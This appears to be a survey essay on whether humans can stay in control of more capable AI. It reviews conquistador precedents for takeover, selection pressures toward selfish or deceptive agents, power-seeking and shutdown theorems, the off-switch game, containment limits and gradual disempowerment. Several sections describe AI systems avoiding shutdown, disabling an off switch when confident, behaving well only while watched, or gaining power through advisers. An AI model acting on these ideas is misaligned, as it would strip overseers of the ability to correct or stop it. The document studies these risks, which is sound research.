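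Vinding also rejects the common picture of a scale on which a dull person and Einstein stand close together with AI far above them both. He tests this picture using chess ratings. In the Elo system, the difference between two players' ratings predicts their results. A beginner has a rating of about 300, the highest rating any human has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2882, and estimates for the best possible player are around 3600. The gap between a beginner and Carlsen is more than three times the estimated gap between Carlsen and the best possible player. Computers took more than four decades, and a millionfold increase in computing power, to get from beating a novice to beating the world champion in 1997.

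These figures show that human ability covers a wide range, at least in chess, but not that the remaining gap is harmless. Under the Elo system, a player rated d points below an opponent can expect an average score of 1/(1 + 10^(d/400)) per game, where a win counts as one and a draw as half. For Carlsen against a perfect player, d is 718 and the expected score is 0.016, or fewer than two points in a hundred games. Dominance depends on who wins, so a gap that looks small beside the human range can still decide almost every conflict. Chess exaggerates this effect because it has no luck, hidden information or allies.

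Vinding's first argument has a similar limit. Understanding an opponent helps, but is not enough to win. The Aztecs could talk to the Spanish, bargain with them and kill them in battle, far more than chimpanzees can do with people, but they still lost their empire.

### Cortés, Pizarro and the question of disease

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec empire had several million people, more than 200,000 of them in its capital, Tenochtitlán. Cortés took the city in 1521. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro entered the even larger Inca empire with 168 soldiers, captured its emperor at a meeting and gave orders through him. In AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues from both conquests that a small force can occasionally conquer a large region without an overwhelming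 advantage. A small AI might therefore do the same without godlike technology.

In the final attack on Tenochtitlán, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native allies. Many of these allies resented Aztec rule, including the people of Tlaxcala, a nearby city that joined Cortés in a general uprising. The Spanish later broke their treaties with their allies and took control of the whole region.

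In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo describes conquest as a diplomatic process in which a newcomer persuades people to obey. Each victory brings allies for the next battle, so the newcomer never has to be stronger than everyone at once. He suggests that an AI takeover might begin as a struggle between two groups of people, one of which has AI advisers. The group with the advisers would win, but by then the advisers would be giving the orders.

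Disease is the main competing explanation. A commenter on the AI Impacts post cites estimates that smallpox killed between 60% and 90% of the Inca population within a few years, and that diseases from Europe and Africa killed 90–95% of the native population of the Americas. Smallpox had killed the Inca emperor Huayna Capac before Pizarro arrived, and two of his sons then fought a civil war. The commenter adds that Europeans could not conquer most African societies until the late nineteenth century. Those societies had similar or less advanced technology, but their people had immunity to the diseases Europeans carried.

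The highest estimate covers more than a century, so many of those deaths came after the conquests. Smallpox also killed Cortés's allies. Kokotajlo, who is not a historian, at first accepted that his lesson might hold only "in times of chaos & disruption", but he withdrew that concession after reading three long histories of the conquests. His best evidence is a third case, Afonso de Albuquerque, who by 1513 had captured strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, usually with about a thousand European soldiers. Neither plague nor civil war helped him, and in several battles his enemies had more cannons. But Afonso wanted only ports, so his success does not show that 168 soldiers could have conquered a healthy, united Inca empire.

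None of the three conquerors belonged to a more intelligent species. Their advantages came from what Europeans had learned, including how to make steel and sail across oceans. These advantages had limits, and many of Cortés's men swapped their metal armour for the Aztecs' cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good. Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors with Spanish weapons and training could have conquered Mexico, and thinks experience of earlier conquests made much of the difference. The cases therefore support the worry that a modest lead in knowledge and strategy can be enough when the other side is divided, but not the claim that better brains bring dominance.

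These cases are weaker evidence of how often this happens. Kokotajlo estimates that between six and a dozen other expeditions wandered around the Americas, found little and died of starvation or other causes. The Americas had no other empires of comparable size for Europeans to attack and fail to conquer, so nobody can work out a reliable success rate.

### Why many colonies regained independence

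AI Impacts argues that a difference in power need not be permanent, because most colonised countries have eventually become independent. Mexico became independent in 1821, three hundred years after the fall of Tenochtitlán, and more than eighty colonies have done so since 1945. Spanish control was also incomplete. The Spanish at first governed through local nobles and existing tribute systems, and according to one commenter on Kokotajlo's talk, the last native rebellion in Mexico ended only in 1933.

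Colonised peoples had advantages that humans under AI rule might lack. They usually remained the majority, and their rulers needed their labour. They could also learn the rulers' languages, adopt their weapons and political ideas, and use these to win independence. In Australia and the United States, however, settlers took most of the land and came to outnumber the original inhabitants, who never regained control. AI systems could multiply much faster than settlers, and they could keep learning while people tried to catch up. The history of independence is therefore most encouraging if AI systems still need people.

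### When the less able govern the more able

In another argument on AI Impacts' list, "loss of control via inferiority", people lose control of the future without being conquered. AI systems become much better than people at making decisions, so people hand most decisions to them. AI Impacts replies that people already use software that is far better than they are at its task without losing power to it. It adds that people deal with companies more competent than any single customer by keeping track of which ones they can trust and making them compete.

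Ordinary institutions offer many similar cases. Voters know less about interest rates than central bankers do, but they can remove the government that appoints the bankers. Shareholders know less about a business than its managers do, but they can vote out its directors. A government may employ fewer and less skilled engineers than the companies it regulates, but it has courts and police. In each case, the less able party has a power it can use without winning an argument.

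This power works only if somebody will enforce it. The sultans of Egypt bought enslaved boys and trained them as elite soldiers, the Mamluks, who seized the throne in 1250. The English East India Company kept its own army and ruled much of India until the British government took over in 1858. The less able party's control depends on the more able party not also controlling the weapons. A country that gave its army and police work to AI systems would remove that condition.

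The less able also need to be able to see whether the results are good. A patient who cannot judge an operation can still tell whether the pain has stopped. Shareholders rely on auditors to tell them how a company is doing. Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the energy company Enron, approved misleading accounts, and shareholders learned the truth only shortly before Enron went bankrupt in 2001. Rivalry among experts helps, because a second doctor has little reason to hide the first one's mistake. A second opinion from a copy of the same AI system would be much less useful.

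Managers and experts also live under the same conditions as the people they serve. They pay taxes, get ill and can go to prison, which gives them reasons to respect the arrangement. An AI system might have none of these reasons, so people would need a substitute, such as deference built in by its designers. The examples show that less able people can control more able ones, but each relies on features that AI could lack.

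Ability can even be a disadvantage in some conflicts. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and the one who swerves loses face. If one driver visibly throws away the steering wheel, a rational opponent will swerve. A commenter on *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* uses this to argue that a less intelligent party can beat a more intelligent one by committing first. People might make a similar commitment by setting up a rule that automatically shuts down a data centre if an AI system misbehaves. The threat would work only if the system aimed to avoid the shutdown, predicted that the rule would be carried out and could not disable it beforehand.

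### Whether competition breeds selfish AI

All these arrangements assume that people keep choosing which AI systems to use. Dan Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition will increasingly determine which ones they use. He starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, they pass on their traits, and some traits lead to more copies than others. AI systems meet all three, since companies build different models, base new ones on old ones and abandon those that fail. Hendrycks adds that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, so he expects the most influential AI agents to be selfish.

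He gives the example of two companies that use AI agents. One company tells its agent never to break the law, and the other tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent can do everything the first can, and more, so it will tend to earn more, and other companies will copy it. Dishonest agents can therefore spread even if no one wants them. Agents that gain influence or persuade people not to switch them off would spread for the same reason. A generation of AI systems could last minutes instead of decades, leaving people little time to notice the change.

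Boudry and Friederich accept that AI meets Lewontin's conditions but say that dogs meet them too. Breeders have made most dogs friendly and obedient by preventing aggressive ones from reproducing. Blind selection tends to produce selfishness, much more than selection by someone with foresight does. By this test AI is domesticated, because people decide which models to train, release and withdraw. It would become feral if it could copy itself without human supervision. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that feral superintelligent systems competing for resources would be a grave danger.

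They also point out that domestication does not guarantee safety, since some people breed dogs to fight and an army may want lethal machines. Domestication is also never complete. Boudry (2025), in *The Selfish Machine*, notes that cattle and pigs still struggle against slaughter after thousands of years of breeding. Unlike domesticated animals, however, AI did not start out wild. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that developers select AI for usefulness, which makes it submissive and inclined to flatter its users. According to the paper, the danger is that such systems will confirm people's unhealthy beliefs.

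Boudry and Friederich use aviation to answer the point about competition. Airlines compete fiercely, but flying has become much safer, because passengers want safety, regulators demand it and an airline with a bad record loses customers. Nuclear power has also become safer. Both industries deal with failures that engineers understand well, whereas AI has many more uses and its inner workings are largely opaque. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge these differences but do not think they would favour selfishness, since breeders produced tame animals long before anyone knew about genes.

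*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) has since tested what kind of AI agents a market can breed. The researchers set up groups of twenty agents to answer arithmetic questions. All the agents used the same language model and differed only in their written instructions. Each began with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. The researchers removed agents that went bankrupt and replaced them with altered copies of the most profitable ones. No agent knew the rules or received any feedback.

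One market fined agents 500 units for each wrong answer. Over 25 rounds, average accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. The other market had no fine for errors but charged one unit for each token, the small piece of text a language model produces at each step. An agent that used the initial average of 309 tokens lost 209 units a round and went bankrupt in the fifth round. Average use fell to 160 tokens. Accuracy fell from 37% to 10% because the model needs to write out its working to get the sums right. The surviving instructions contained phrases such as "You are a silent calculator".

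When the researchers replaced agents at random instead, accuracy did not fall, so the charge for tokens caused the collapse. The agents did not become selfish in Hendrycks's sense, since they had no aims and could not plan. In Boudry and Friederich's terms, they were fully domesticated, because the researchers controlled all reproduction. The market still produced a trait that nobody had asked for. A real customer would soon stop paying for wrong sums, but might not notice bad legal advice or a hidden flaw in a program.

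*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) reaches a related result with a mathematical model. In the model, behaviour that benefits people slows an AI system's own growth, but people can compensate by repairing the systems they like or giving them more resources. If people cannot identify the right systems with at least a certain accuracy, selection favours no helpful behaviour. Dog breeders could tell which dogs bit, but an AI system that understood how people were choosing might behave well only while they watched.

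Boudry and Friederich answer that a system would hide its selfishness only if it were already selfish, so deception cannot explain where the selfishness came from. That is a fair reply to Hendrycks, but it does not answer Russell's argument that a system has a reason to avoid interference simply because it has an objective to complete. Their paper does not address that argument.

The remaining disagreement is largely about how close AI is to becoming feral. The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels warned in 2026 that AI capable of evolving could become a serious threat. They distinguish "breeder" settings, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" settings, in which selection arises without human control. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry finds this distinction useful and matches it to his own, but he thinks they exaggerate how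 near the danger is. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) invokes the precautionary principle, under which a lack of certainty does not justify delaying affordable measures against serious harm.

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want regulators to measure how far a system has moved from one setting towards the other. Computing power would be an obvious thing to track. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) notes that even when AI designs its own successors, people will at first decide which systems receive computing power, and so which ones multiply. If AI systems also took over that decision, Boudry and Friederich expect them to plan their own evolution instead of leaving it to blind selection. People would then escape the danger Hendrycks describes, but they would no longer be the breeders.

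## Mathematical results on power, shutdown and containment

Animals and empires are poor guides to how an agent with a goal but no evolutionary past would behave, so several researchers have tried to prove what such an agent would do, or what people could do about it. A proof is certain only for the world its author defines, and the disputes are mostly about how closely the real world resembles that simplified world.

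### Why most goals favour staying on

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned the informal claim that most goals favour gaining resources into a set of theorems. They used a Markov decision process, a standard model in AI research that consists of a finite list of possible states of the world, the actions open to the agent in each state, and the states those actions lead to. A reward function gives each state a number for how well it serves the agent's goal. The optimal policy is the rule for choosing actions that collects the most reward over time, with later rewards counting for less if the agent is impatient.

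A small decision tree shows the idea. A machine can accept shutdown, in which case it stays off for good, or it can stay on and then move to one of two final states, A or B. Suppose that a goal gives the values 1, 2 and 3 to the three final states. There are six ways to do this:

| Value of Off | Value of A | Value of B | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Accept shutdown |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Accept shutdown |
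| 2 | 3 | 1 | Stay on |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Stay on |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Stay on |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Stay on |

Staying on is best for four of the six goals. If the machine could reach 99 final states by staying on, that choice would be best for 99 of every 100 goals.

The proof takes any goal for which shutdown is best and exchanges the values of Off and A, which gives a goal for which staying on is best. Every goal that favours shutdown has a different partner of this kind, so goals that favour shutdown cannot outnumber goals that favour staying on. Turner and colleagues apply the same exchange to much larger problems, in which an agent chooses between two paths and one path offers a copy of everything the other offers, and perhaps more. They prove that "most goals" favour the path with more options, but only in the sense that, however the agent's rewards start out, at least as many rearrangements of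 them favour that path as favour the one with fewer.

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. The power of a state s is (1 − γ)/γ times the average of V(s) − R(s) over possible reward functions. V(s) is the most reward the agent can collect starting from s, and R(s) is the reward for being in s now, which the agent can no longer influence. The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1 and is close to 1 for a patient agent. The factor (1 − γ)/γ stops power from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

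If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a machine that is permanently off gets one draw, which averages 1/2. A machine that can settle in either of two states gets the better of two draws, which averages 2/3. In one example, a robot can enter a room with two spots, where it can stay in one but must leave the other at once. For a very patient robot, the power of that position is 7/12, which is between 1/2 and 2/3.

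The shutdown result concerns agents that maximise their average reward over unlimited time. Such agents tend not to end up in any one particular state. A robot may pass through the middle of a room and move on, but it can never leave the off state, so for most goals it does best to avoid shutdown. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man, in which ghosts kill the player. If the rules stayed the same but arbitrary rewards replaced the score, running straight into a ghost would still be a mistake under most rewards, because a living player can reach thousands of other lasting situations.

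This result is not true by definition. Turner and colleagues construct a case in which one move leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3, yet the second move is best for two thirds of random goals. Power measures how well an agent can do on average across goals, and a move can lead to a higher average without being best for most goals.

### Why this does not predict a takeover

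Turner and colleagues point out that their theorems cover only optimal policies in finite worlds that the agent can observe completely, while trained systems are rarely optimal. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli later removed the requirement of optimality in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). Their result covers many imperfect ways of making decisions, as long as changing the agent's settings can redirect it from one outcome to another. But the step from avoiding shutdown to taking resources from everyone else is only a conjecture in the original paper.

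In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that this missing step is the crucial one. An argument that AI would take over has to show that many agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. The theorems show only that an agent tends to put itself in a good position to achieve its goals, whatever they are. An agent that wanted to save the whales or benefit humanity would also seek power in this sense.

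Thorstad also tests the method of counting states. He replaces the single off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the machine can move between but never leave, in which it might do something like count sheep. In the small tree above, replacing Off with five such states would make Dreamland the best choice for five goals in seven. If the theorems predict behaviour, people could make machines safe by building a big enough Dreamland. If a clever agent would treat all the sheep-counting states as much the same, the number of states is a poor guide to what it will do, and little follows from shutdown being only one state.

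A clever agent would surely treat them as nearly the same. That is a serious problem for the counting argument but not for Russell's informal one, which does not count states. An agent that has to keep a city's lights on would stay out of Dreamland, however large Dreamland is, because the lights would go out if it entered.

Thorstad's third objection is that rearranging an agent's values reveals little about the agent. Someone who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100 would become a robber if the two numbers changed places. But upbringing makes the first set of values far more likely than the second, so the swap doesn't show that this person only narrowly avoided becoming a robber. Training may likewise make some values far more likely than others in machines. Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to specify a good reward, but add that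 this may be hard.

Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar added training to the model in 2023. They assume that training makes an agent behave well in the situations it has met, and that every reward function consistent with this behaviour is equally likely. Rewards for unfamiliar situations can then be anything, so the swapping argument still works there. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) replies that trained systems apply what they have learned to new cases. In his example, a model that has learned to leave other people's garden snakes alone will probably leave an albino one alone too, even if it has never come across one. He is right that the assumption of equal likelihood does not fit current models. Researchers need experiments to find out how well these models' training carries over to shutdown, because they cannot learn this from a theorem about arbitrary rewards.

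The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), assumes for the sake of argument that a superintelligence's desires are random. He models them as a function that gives a number to each way the world could turn out. The numbers are independent, have the same average and are as likely to fall above it as below it by any given amount. In a single decision between two acts, the difference in their expected value is then a weighted sum of symmetric random numbers, so each act is equally likely to be the better one, even if one is "acquire resources" and the other is "do nothing".

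In decisions with more acts or more steps, Gallow does find three biases:

- **Leaving less to chance.** An act with many possible outcomes averages over them, so its value tends to be middling, and a middling value seldom wins against several rivals.
- **Keeping the same desires.** An agent whose desires change is less likely to go on pursuing its present ones.
- **Having more choices later.** This agrees with Turner and colleagues, but Gallow stresses that it is not a bias towards survival, resources or power.

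In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler dispute the bias towards keeping desires, arguing that an agent can be rational about means without preserving its goals.

All three biases mean only that random desires favour some acts more often than chance. In a choice among ten acts, an act counts as favoured if random desires would favour it 12% of the time rather than 10%. Like Grace, Gallow distinguishes what would be useful to have from what is worth pursuing. A superintelligence that wanted only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would delay the delivery if it stopped to gather resources. Gallow concludes that the biases at best weakly support the view that catastrophe is the default outcome.

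His result does not show that takeover is unlikely, because real AI systems will not have random desires. Companies train agents to complete projects and earn money, and these aims give more reason to gather resources than a random desire does. But training can also teach restraint. Neither set of theorems covers these effects of training.

### The off-switch game

Designers might avoid the problem by building a machine that aims to serve a person but is uncertain about what the person wants. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2016) analyses such a machine. The machine is considering an action whose worth to the person, U, only the person knows. It can act at once, bypassing the person; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the machine off.

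Suppose the action is worth +40 with probability 0.6 and −50 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 40 − 0.4 × 50 = 4 on average. If the machine waits and the person judges perfectly, the person allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 40 = 24. The machine gains an average of 20 by leaving the off switch alone.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this holds in general. If the person judges perfectly, waiting is never worse than acting or switching off, and it is strictly better whenever the machine assigns some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad. Acting yields U and switching off yields 0, while waiting yields whichever is larger in each case, so its average payoff is at least as high as that of either alternative.

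The machine defers because the person's choice carries information. If the person pressed the switch at random, waiting would never beat the better of the other two options.

People also make mistakes. Suppose the machine is 95% sure the action is good, and the person misjudges it one time in ten. Acting is worth 0.95 × 40 − 0.05 × 50 = 35.5. If the machine waits, the person allows a good action nine times in ten and a bad one once in ten, so waiting is worth 0.95 × 0.9 × 40 − 0.05 × 0.1 × 50 = 33.95. By its own calculation, the machine now serves the person better if it bypasses the switch.

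With the same payoffs, waiting beats acting only if the person's error rate is below 50(1 − p) / (50(1 − p) + 40p), where p is the probability that the action is good:

| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a perfect judge | Waiting is better if the person errs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4 | 24 | 45% of the time |
| 80% | 22 | 32 | 24% |
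| 95% | 35.5 | 38 | 6% |
| 99% | 39.1 | 39.6 | 1.2% |

A machine has less reason to defer to a person as its confidence in its own judgment grows relative to the person's reliability. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a machine that is completely certain will defer only to a person whose judgment is perfect. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches the same conclusion for a version of the off-switch game in which the person first tells the machine something about their preferences. If the person is fallible, a machine that is certain will disable the switch.

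Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that the machine is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence it has, so designers cannot simply make it as uncertain as possible. Extra uncertainty makes it more deferential but less useful. This loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions it has to choose from, and a general AI would have a great many.

The result is a problem for human dominance because a more able machine will often be more certain than people, and with good reason. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not let the toddler switch it off. If a superintelligence's confidence were as well founded as the car's, people would get what is good for them but have no more say than the toddler. They could not correct the machine if its confidence were misplaced.

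The size of the possible harm also matters. If a bad action is worth −5,000 instead of −50, and the machine is again 95% sure and the person again errs one time in ten, then acting is worth −212, switching off 0 and waiting 9.2, so the machine waits. A machine that gives enough weight to rare disasters could therefore defer to fallible people on the decisions that matter most to them but ignore them on small ones.

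The game assumes much of what people would need to achieve, because the machine already aims only to benefit the person. The machine also makes only one decision, and the person is its only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a machine with other sources might disable its off switch, learn the answer elsewhere and then decide for itself.

### Thornley's theorem and his way out

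In *The Shutdown Problem* (2024), the philosopher Elliott Thornley drops the assumption that the machine serves people. He looks for an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause a press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. In Thorstad's account of the argument, the agent can leave the button alone, make a press less likely, or make it more likely.

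Thornley makes six assumptions about the agent. Its preferences do not depend on which other options are available. They are transitive, meaning that if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it prefers X to Z. It prefers a higher chance of a better prospect, and it is indifferent to shifting probability between prospects that it ranks equally. It plans by working backwards from what it expects to choose later. It cares about tampering with the button only because of the results.

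Under these assumptions, an agent will reliably prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen if it stays on, and will reliably press the button itself if it prefers what it expects after shutdown. Suppose that staying on is worth 10 to the agent and shutdown 2, and that someone will press the button with probability 0.5 if the agent does nothing. Leaving the button alone then has an expected value of 6. If tampering cuts the probability to 0.1, the expected value rises to 9.2, and because tampering does not itself reduce this value, the agent tampers. If the two values were swapped, the agent would do best to raise the probability.

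An agent that ranked the two prospects exactly equally would leave the button alone, but a small change to either prospect can break the tie. For example, a delivery robot might be indifferent between shutting down now with three parcels delivered and running until tomorrow with five. If a customer adds a sixth parcel for tomorrow, the robot will prefer to stay on. A useful robot has to prefer delivering more parcels, so it will almost always have a preference about whether it is shut down.

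Thornley's proposed solution is to give the agent no preference between trajectories of different lengths, a condition he calls POST, for "preferences only between same-length trajectories". Having no preference is different from ranking two things equally. Someone who cannot choose between a career in law and one in music will usually still be unable to choose if the law firm offers another hundred dollars. Similarly, a POST robot prefers delivering six parcels before being shut down tomorrow to delivering five, but has no preference between either outcome and being shut down today. It should choose between the lengths at random and do as well as it can within whichever length it gets.

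Carissa Cullen and colleagues, including Thornley, trained agents of this kind in 2026, according to Thorstad. The agents moved around small grids collecting coins, and could step on a button that made the game longer. The researchers scored each agent on neutrality and usefulness. Neutrality is −Σ P(l) log₂ P(l), where P(l) is the probability that the game has length l. With two possible lengths, neutrality is 1 if the agent chooses both equally often and 0 if it always chooses the same one. Usefulness is the number of coins the agent collects divided by the most that any agent could expect to collect in a game of the same length. The trained agents came close to the maximum on both.

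Thorstad objects that this kind of usefulness is not what people want from a machine. Suppose the short game has one coin within reach and the long game has two. An ordinary agent always lengthens the game and collects two coins. A neutral agent lengthens it half the time and averages 1.5 coins, yet both get the maximum usefulness score. If the long game had 101 coins, the neutral agent would average 51, which is 50 fewer than the ordinary agent. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge the difference. The loss may matter less in practice, though, because people can keep a useful machine running themselves. A neutral agent gives up only the coins it would have gained by influencing its own shutdown, which is the influence Thornley wants to remove.

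Thorstad also doubts that people need such a remedy. His dog would rather eat something disgusting it has found on a walk, but drops it when he asks. Thornley's theorem describes what the agent prefers before anyone asks it to stop. An urgent request is evidence that something may be badly wrong, which can make shutdown the better choice, as with the cost of 5,000 in the off-switch game. An agent that respects people's wishes would also mind disobeying them, so it would violate Thornley's assumption that the agent is indifferent to tampering.

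This reply is convincing for an agent that cares at least somewhat about people. But it assumes that designers have given the agent that concern, and a failure to do so is the kind of mistake they would most need a working off switch to correct. Thornley argues that it would be hard to train an agent specifically to dislike tampering with its shutdown button. Thorstad answers that such training is needed only if the agent would otherwise risk catastrophe and ignore requests to stop, and that Thornley's theorem does not show that it would.

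### Why no program can check every program

An off switch is useful only if people know when to press it, so it would help to know in advance which programs will do harm. Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues consider this problem in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016). They conclude that people could not guarantee containment even if they could write a perfectly reliable set of control strategies in a programming language.

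Their argument rests on the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will eventually stop or run for ever. Turing and the logician Alonzo Church showed that no general procedure can do this for every program and input. If such a procedure existed, a programmer could write a program that applies it to the program's own code and does the opposite of the answer. The program would run for ever if the answer was "stops", and stop if the answer was "runs for ever". The procedure would be wrong about this program, so it could not be right about every program.

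This extends to harm because any program can be put inside a larger one that runs the original with no connection to the outside world, then does something harmful if the original stops. The larger program does harm exactly when the original stops. A procedure that could decide for every program whether it will do harm could therefore also solve the halting problem, so no such procedure exists.

The proof has little to do with superintelligence. The harmful program in it can be quite stupid, and the same reasoning shows that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will ever print the letter Q. Programmers have worked under this limit since the first computers. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) notes that the halting problem does not rule out a procedure that gives the right answer for some programs.

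People choose which programs to run, so they do not need to judge every possible one. A checker could approve only programs that it can prove harmless. It would reject some harmless programs, but it would never approve a harmful one. An engineer could also design a system to make the proof easy. If a hospital pump physically cannot deliver more than a safe dose, the engineer can rule out an overdose without predicting what the pump's software will do. Yampolskiy, who argues that people cannot fully control advanced AI, accepts that they can verify a simple program that plays noughts and crosses and never changes.

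It is unclear whether anyone can build a general AI that is checkable in this way. Developers train current models instead of writing their rules by hand, so there is no short list of rules to inspect. Checking every state is impractical even for a small machine, since 300 bits of memory have more possible states than the observable universe has atoms. "Harm" is also hard to define precisely enough for a proof, because it depends on how the world responds. Yampolskiy thinks that partial safety is not enough for a superintelligence. The halting problem does not prove this, because it does not rule out a system designed to be checkable from the start.

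### Ashby's law and the number of responses

People might control an AI system that they cannot predict, as long as they can respond to whatever it does. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby set a limit on this in 1956 with his law of requisite variety, which Chin and colleagues use as a condition of control. *Requisite Variety, Autopoiesis, and Self-organization* (2014) gives a simple version, in which the controller of a system with ten states needs a suitable response to each one.

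Suppose that currents can push a ship 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6 degrees off course, and that the pilot can correct by 2 degrees or by 5. With the best choices, the ship ends up on course or one degree off to either side. Six disturbances divided by two corrections gives three outcomes, and no pilot with two corrections could get fewer. With three corrections (1, 3 and 5 degrees), the pilot can get two outcomes. To hold a single course, the pilot needs six corrections, one for each disturbance.

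The proof is by counting. It assumes that if a controller makes the same response to two different disturbances, the outcomes differ. With D disturbances and R responses, the controller must use some response for at least D/R disturbances. Each of those disturbances leads to a different outcome, so there are at least D/R outcomes.

*Requisite Variety, Autopoiesis, and Self-organization* describes a stronger version of the law of requisite variety, in which a controller must be at least as complex as whatever it controls. But a controller needs responses only to the differences that affect its goal, so the law does not necessarily rule out human control of a superintelligence, even though a superintelligence could do far more things than people have responses for. A prison guard, for example, has to match the ways a prisoner could get out of the building, but not everything the prisoner might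 think or say.

The proof also assumes that the same response to different disturbances gives different outcomes, which is not true of every response. Cutting the power to a computer, for example, ends many kinds of misbehaviour in the same way. The law therefore does not apply to an off switch that the machine cannot disable, though using the switch also ends any useful work the machine was doing.

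People who want to keep the machine working may need help from other machines. *Core and Periphery as Closed-System Precepts for Engineering General Intelligence* (2022) quotes Ashby's remark that a system's "capacity as a regulator cannot exceed its capacity as a channel for variety". A person who takes thirty seconds to review an action can review 960 in an eight-hour day. If a company's AI agents take a million actions a day, reviewing them all takes more than a thousand people. *The CASE Framework* (2026), a proposal for governing AI agents in companies, cites practitioners who say that human review breaks down at this speed and scale. They propose that machines absorb the variety while people set the boundaries and take responsibility for the consequences.

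In arithmetic terms, a supervisor with few responses can match many kinds of trouble with a second machine's help. Suppose an AI system can cause 1,000 kinds of trouble and its supervisor has ten responses. Alone, the supervisor can reduce the trouble to no fewer than 100 outcomes. Now add a machine that sorts the trouble into ten groups and has 100 detailed responses within each group. The supervisor chooses how to treat the group and the machine handles the details, so together they have 10 × 100 = 1,000 responses, enough for every kind of trouble.

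Even with enough responses, the helper may not use them as the supervisor intends. If it groups a dangerous case with harmless ones, the supervisor will choose the wrong treatment and may never find out. *The CASE Framework* calls this the problem of who governs the governor. A second general AI would be as hard to check as the one it watches. A simpler helper is easier to check but can handle fewer kinds of trouble, so people would also have to limit what the main system can do, for instance by denying it access to bank accounts or the internet. Each limit reduces the number of responses they need and the amount of useful work the system can do.

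## Economic models of a world where machines do the work

An AI system that follows every instruction and never resists being shut down can still do a person's job better and more cheaply. If such systems did most of the work and made most of the decisions, people could lose their influence even if no machine ever disobeyed them.

Each step towards that outcome might be sensible. Suppose that an AI system judges loan applications correctly 98% of the time and a bank manager does so 90% of the time, and that their errors are independent. They will disagree on 11.6% of applications, and the system will be right in 84% of those cases. The bank makes more money if it stops the manager from overruling the system, and if it doesn't, it may lose business to a bank that does. The same pressure applies to hiring, investment and military planning.

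Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that delegation alone does not permanently disempower anyone. People may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can reverse the arrangement. The bank's owners, for example, can still get rid of the system if profits fall. People lose control permanently only if they also lose these means of taking it back.

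### How people could lose their leverage

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues explain why people might lose their influence over economies, cultures and states if machines do the work. People exert some of this influence deliberately, such as by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. They also have influence because these systems cannot run without them. A government that ruins its people, for example, loses taxpayers and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter more than the deliberate acts, but is easy to overlook because no society has ever existed without it.

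In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. People mostly produce things for other people, who can pay because they work too. If AI did the work, households would lose their main income, and companies would have less reason to make what households want. Kulveit and colleagues expect several pressures to shift work from people to AI. Companies that insist on human oversight will be slower than their rivals. Governments tax and regulate employment much more heavily than software. People will also stop learning skills that they expect machines to take over, which makes the machines more necessary.

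If machines do the work, people could grow richer but direct a shrinking share of the economy. In a worse case, AI-run businesses could outbid people for land and energy until some cannot afford food.

The argument about culture is that ideas and customs have always needed people to spread them, so an idea that destroyed its followers tended to die out with them. If AI systems wrote, selected and passed on most of what people read and watch, a harmful idea could outlive the communities it damaged. Kulveit and colleagues' early example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile persona that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users and journalists published its conversations, which entered the training data of later models, and other companies' models could then adopt the persona after a few lines of prompting. This shows that a persona can pass between models through published text,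 but it is weak evidence that culture could escape human influence, because people chose to publish the conversations and companies now usually adjust their models to suppress the persona.

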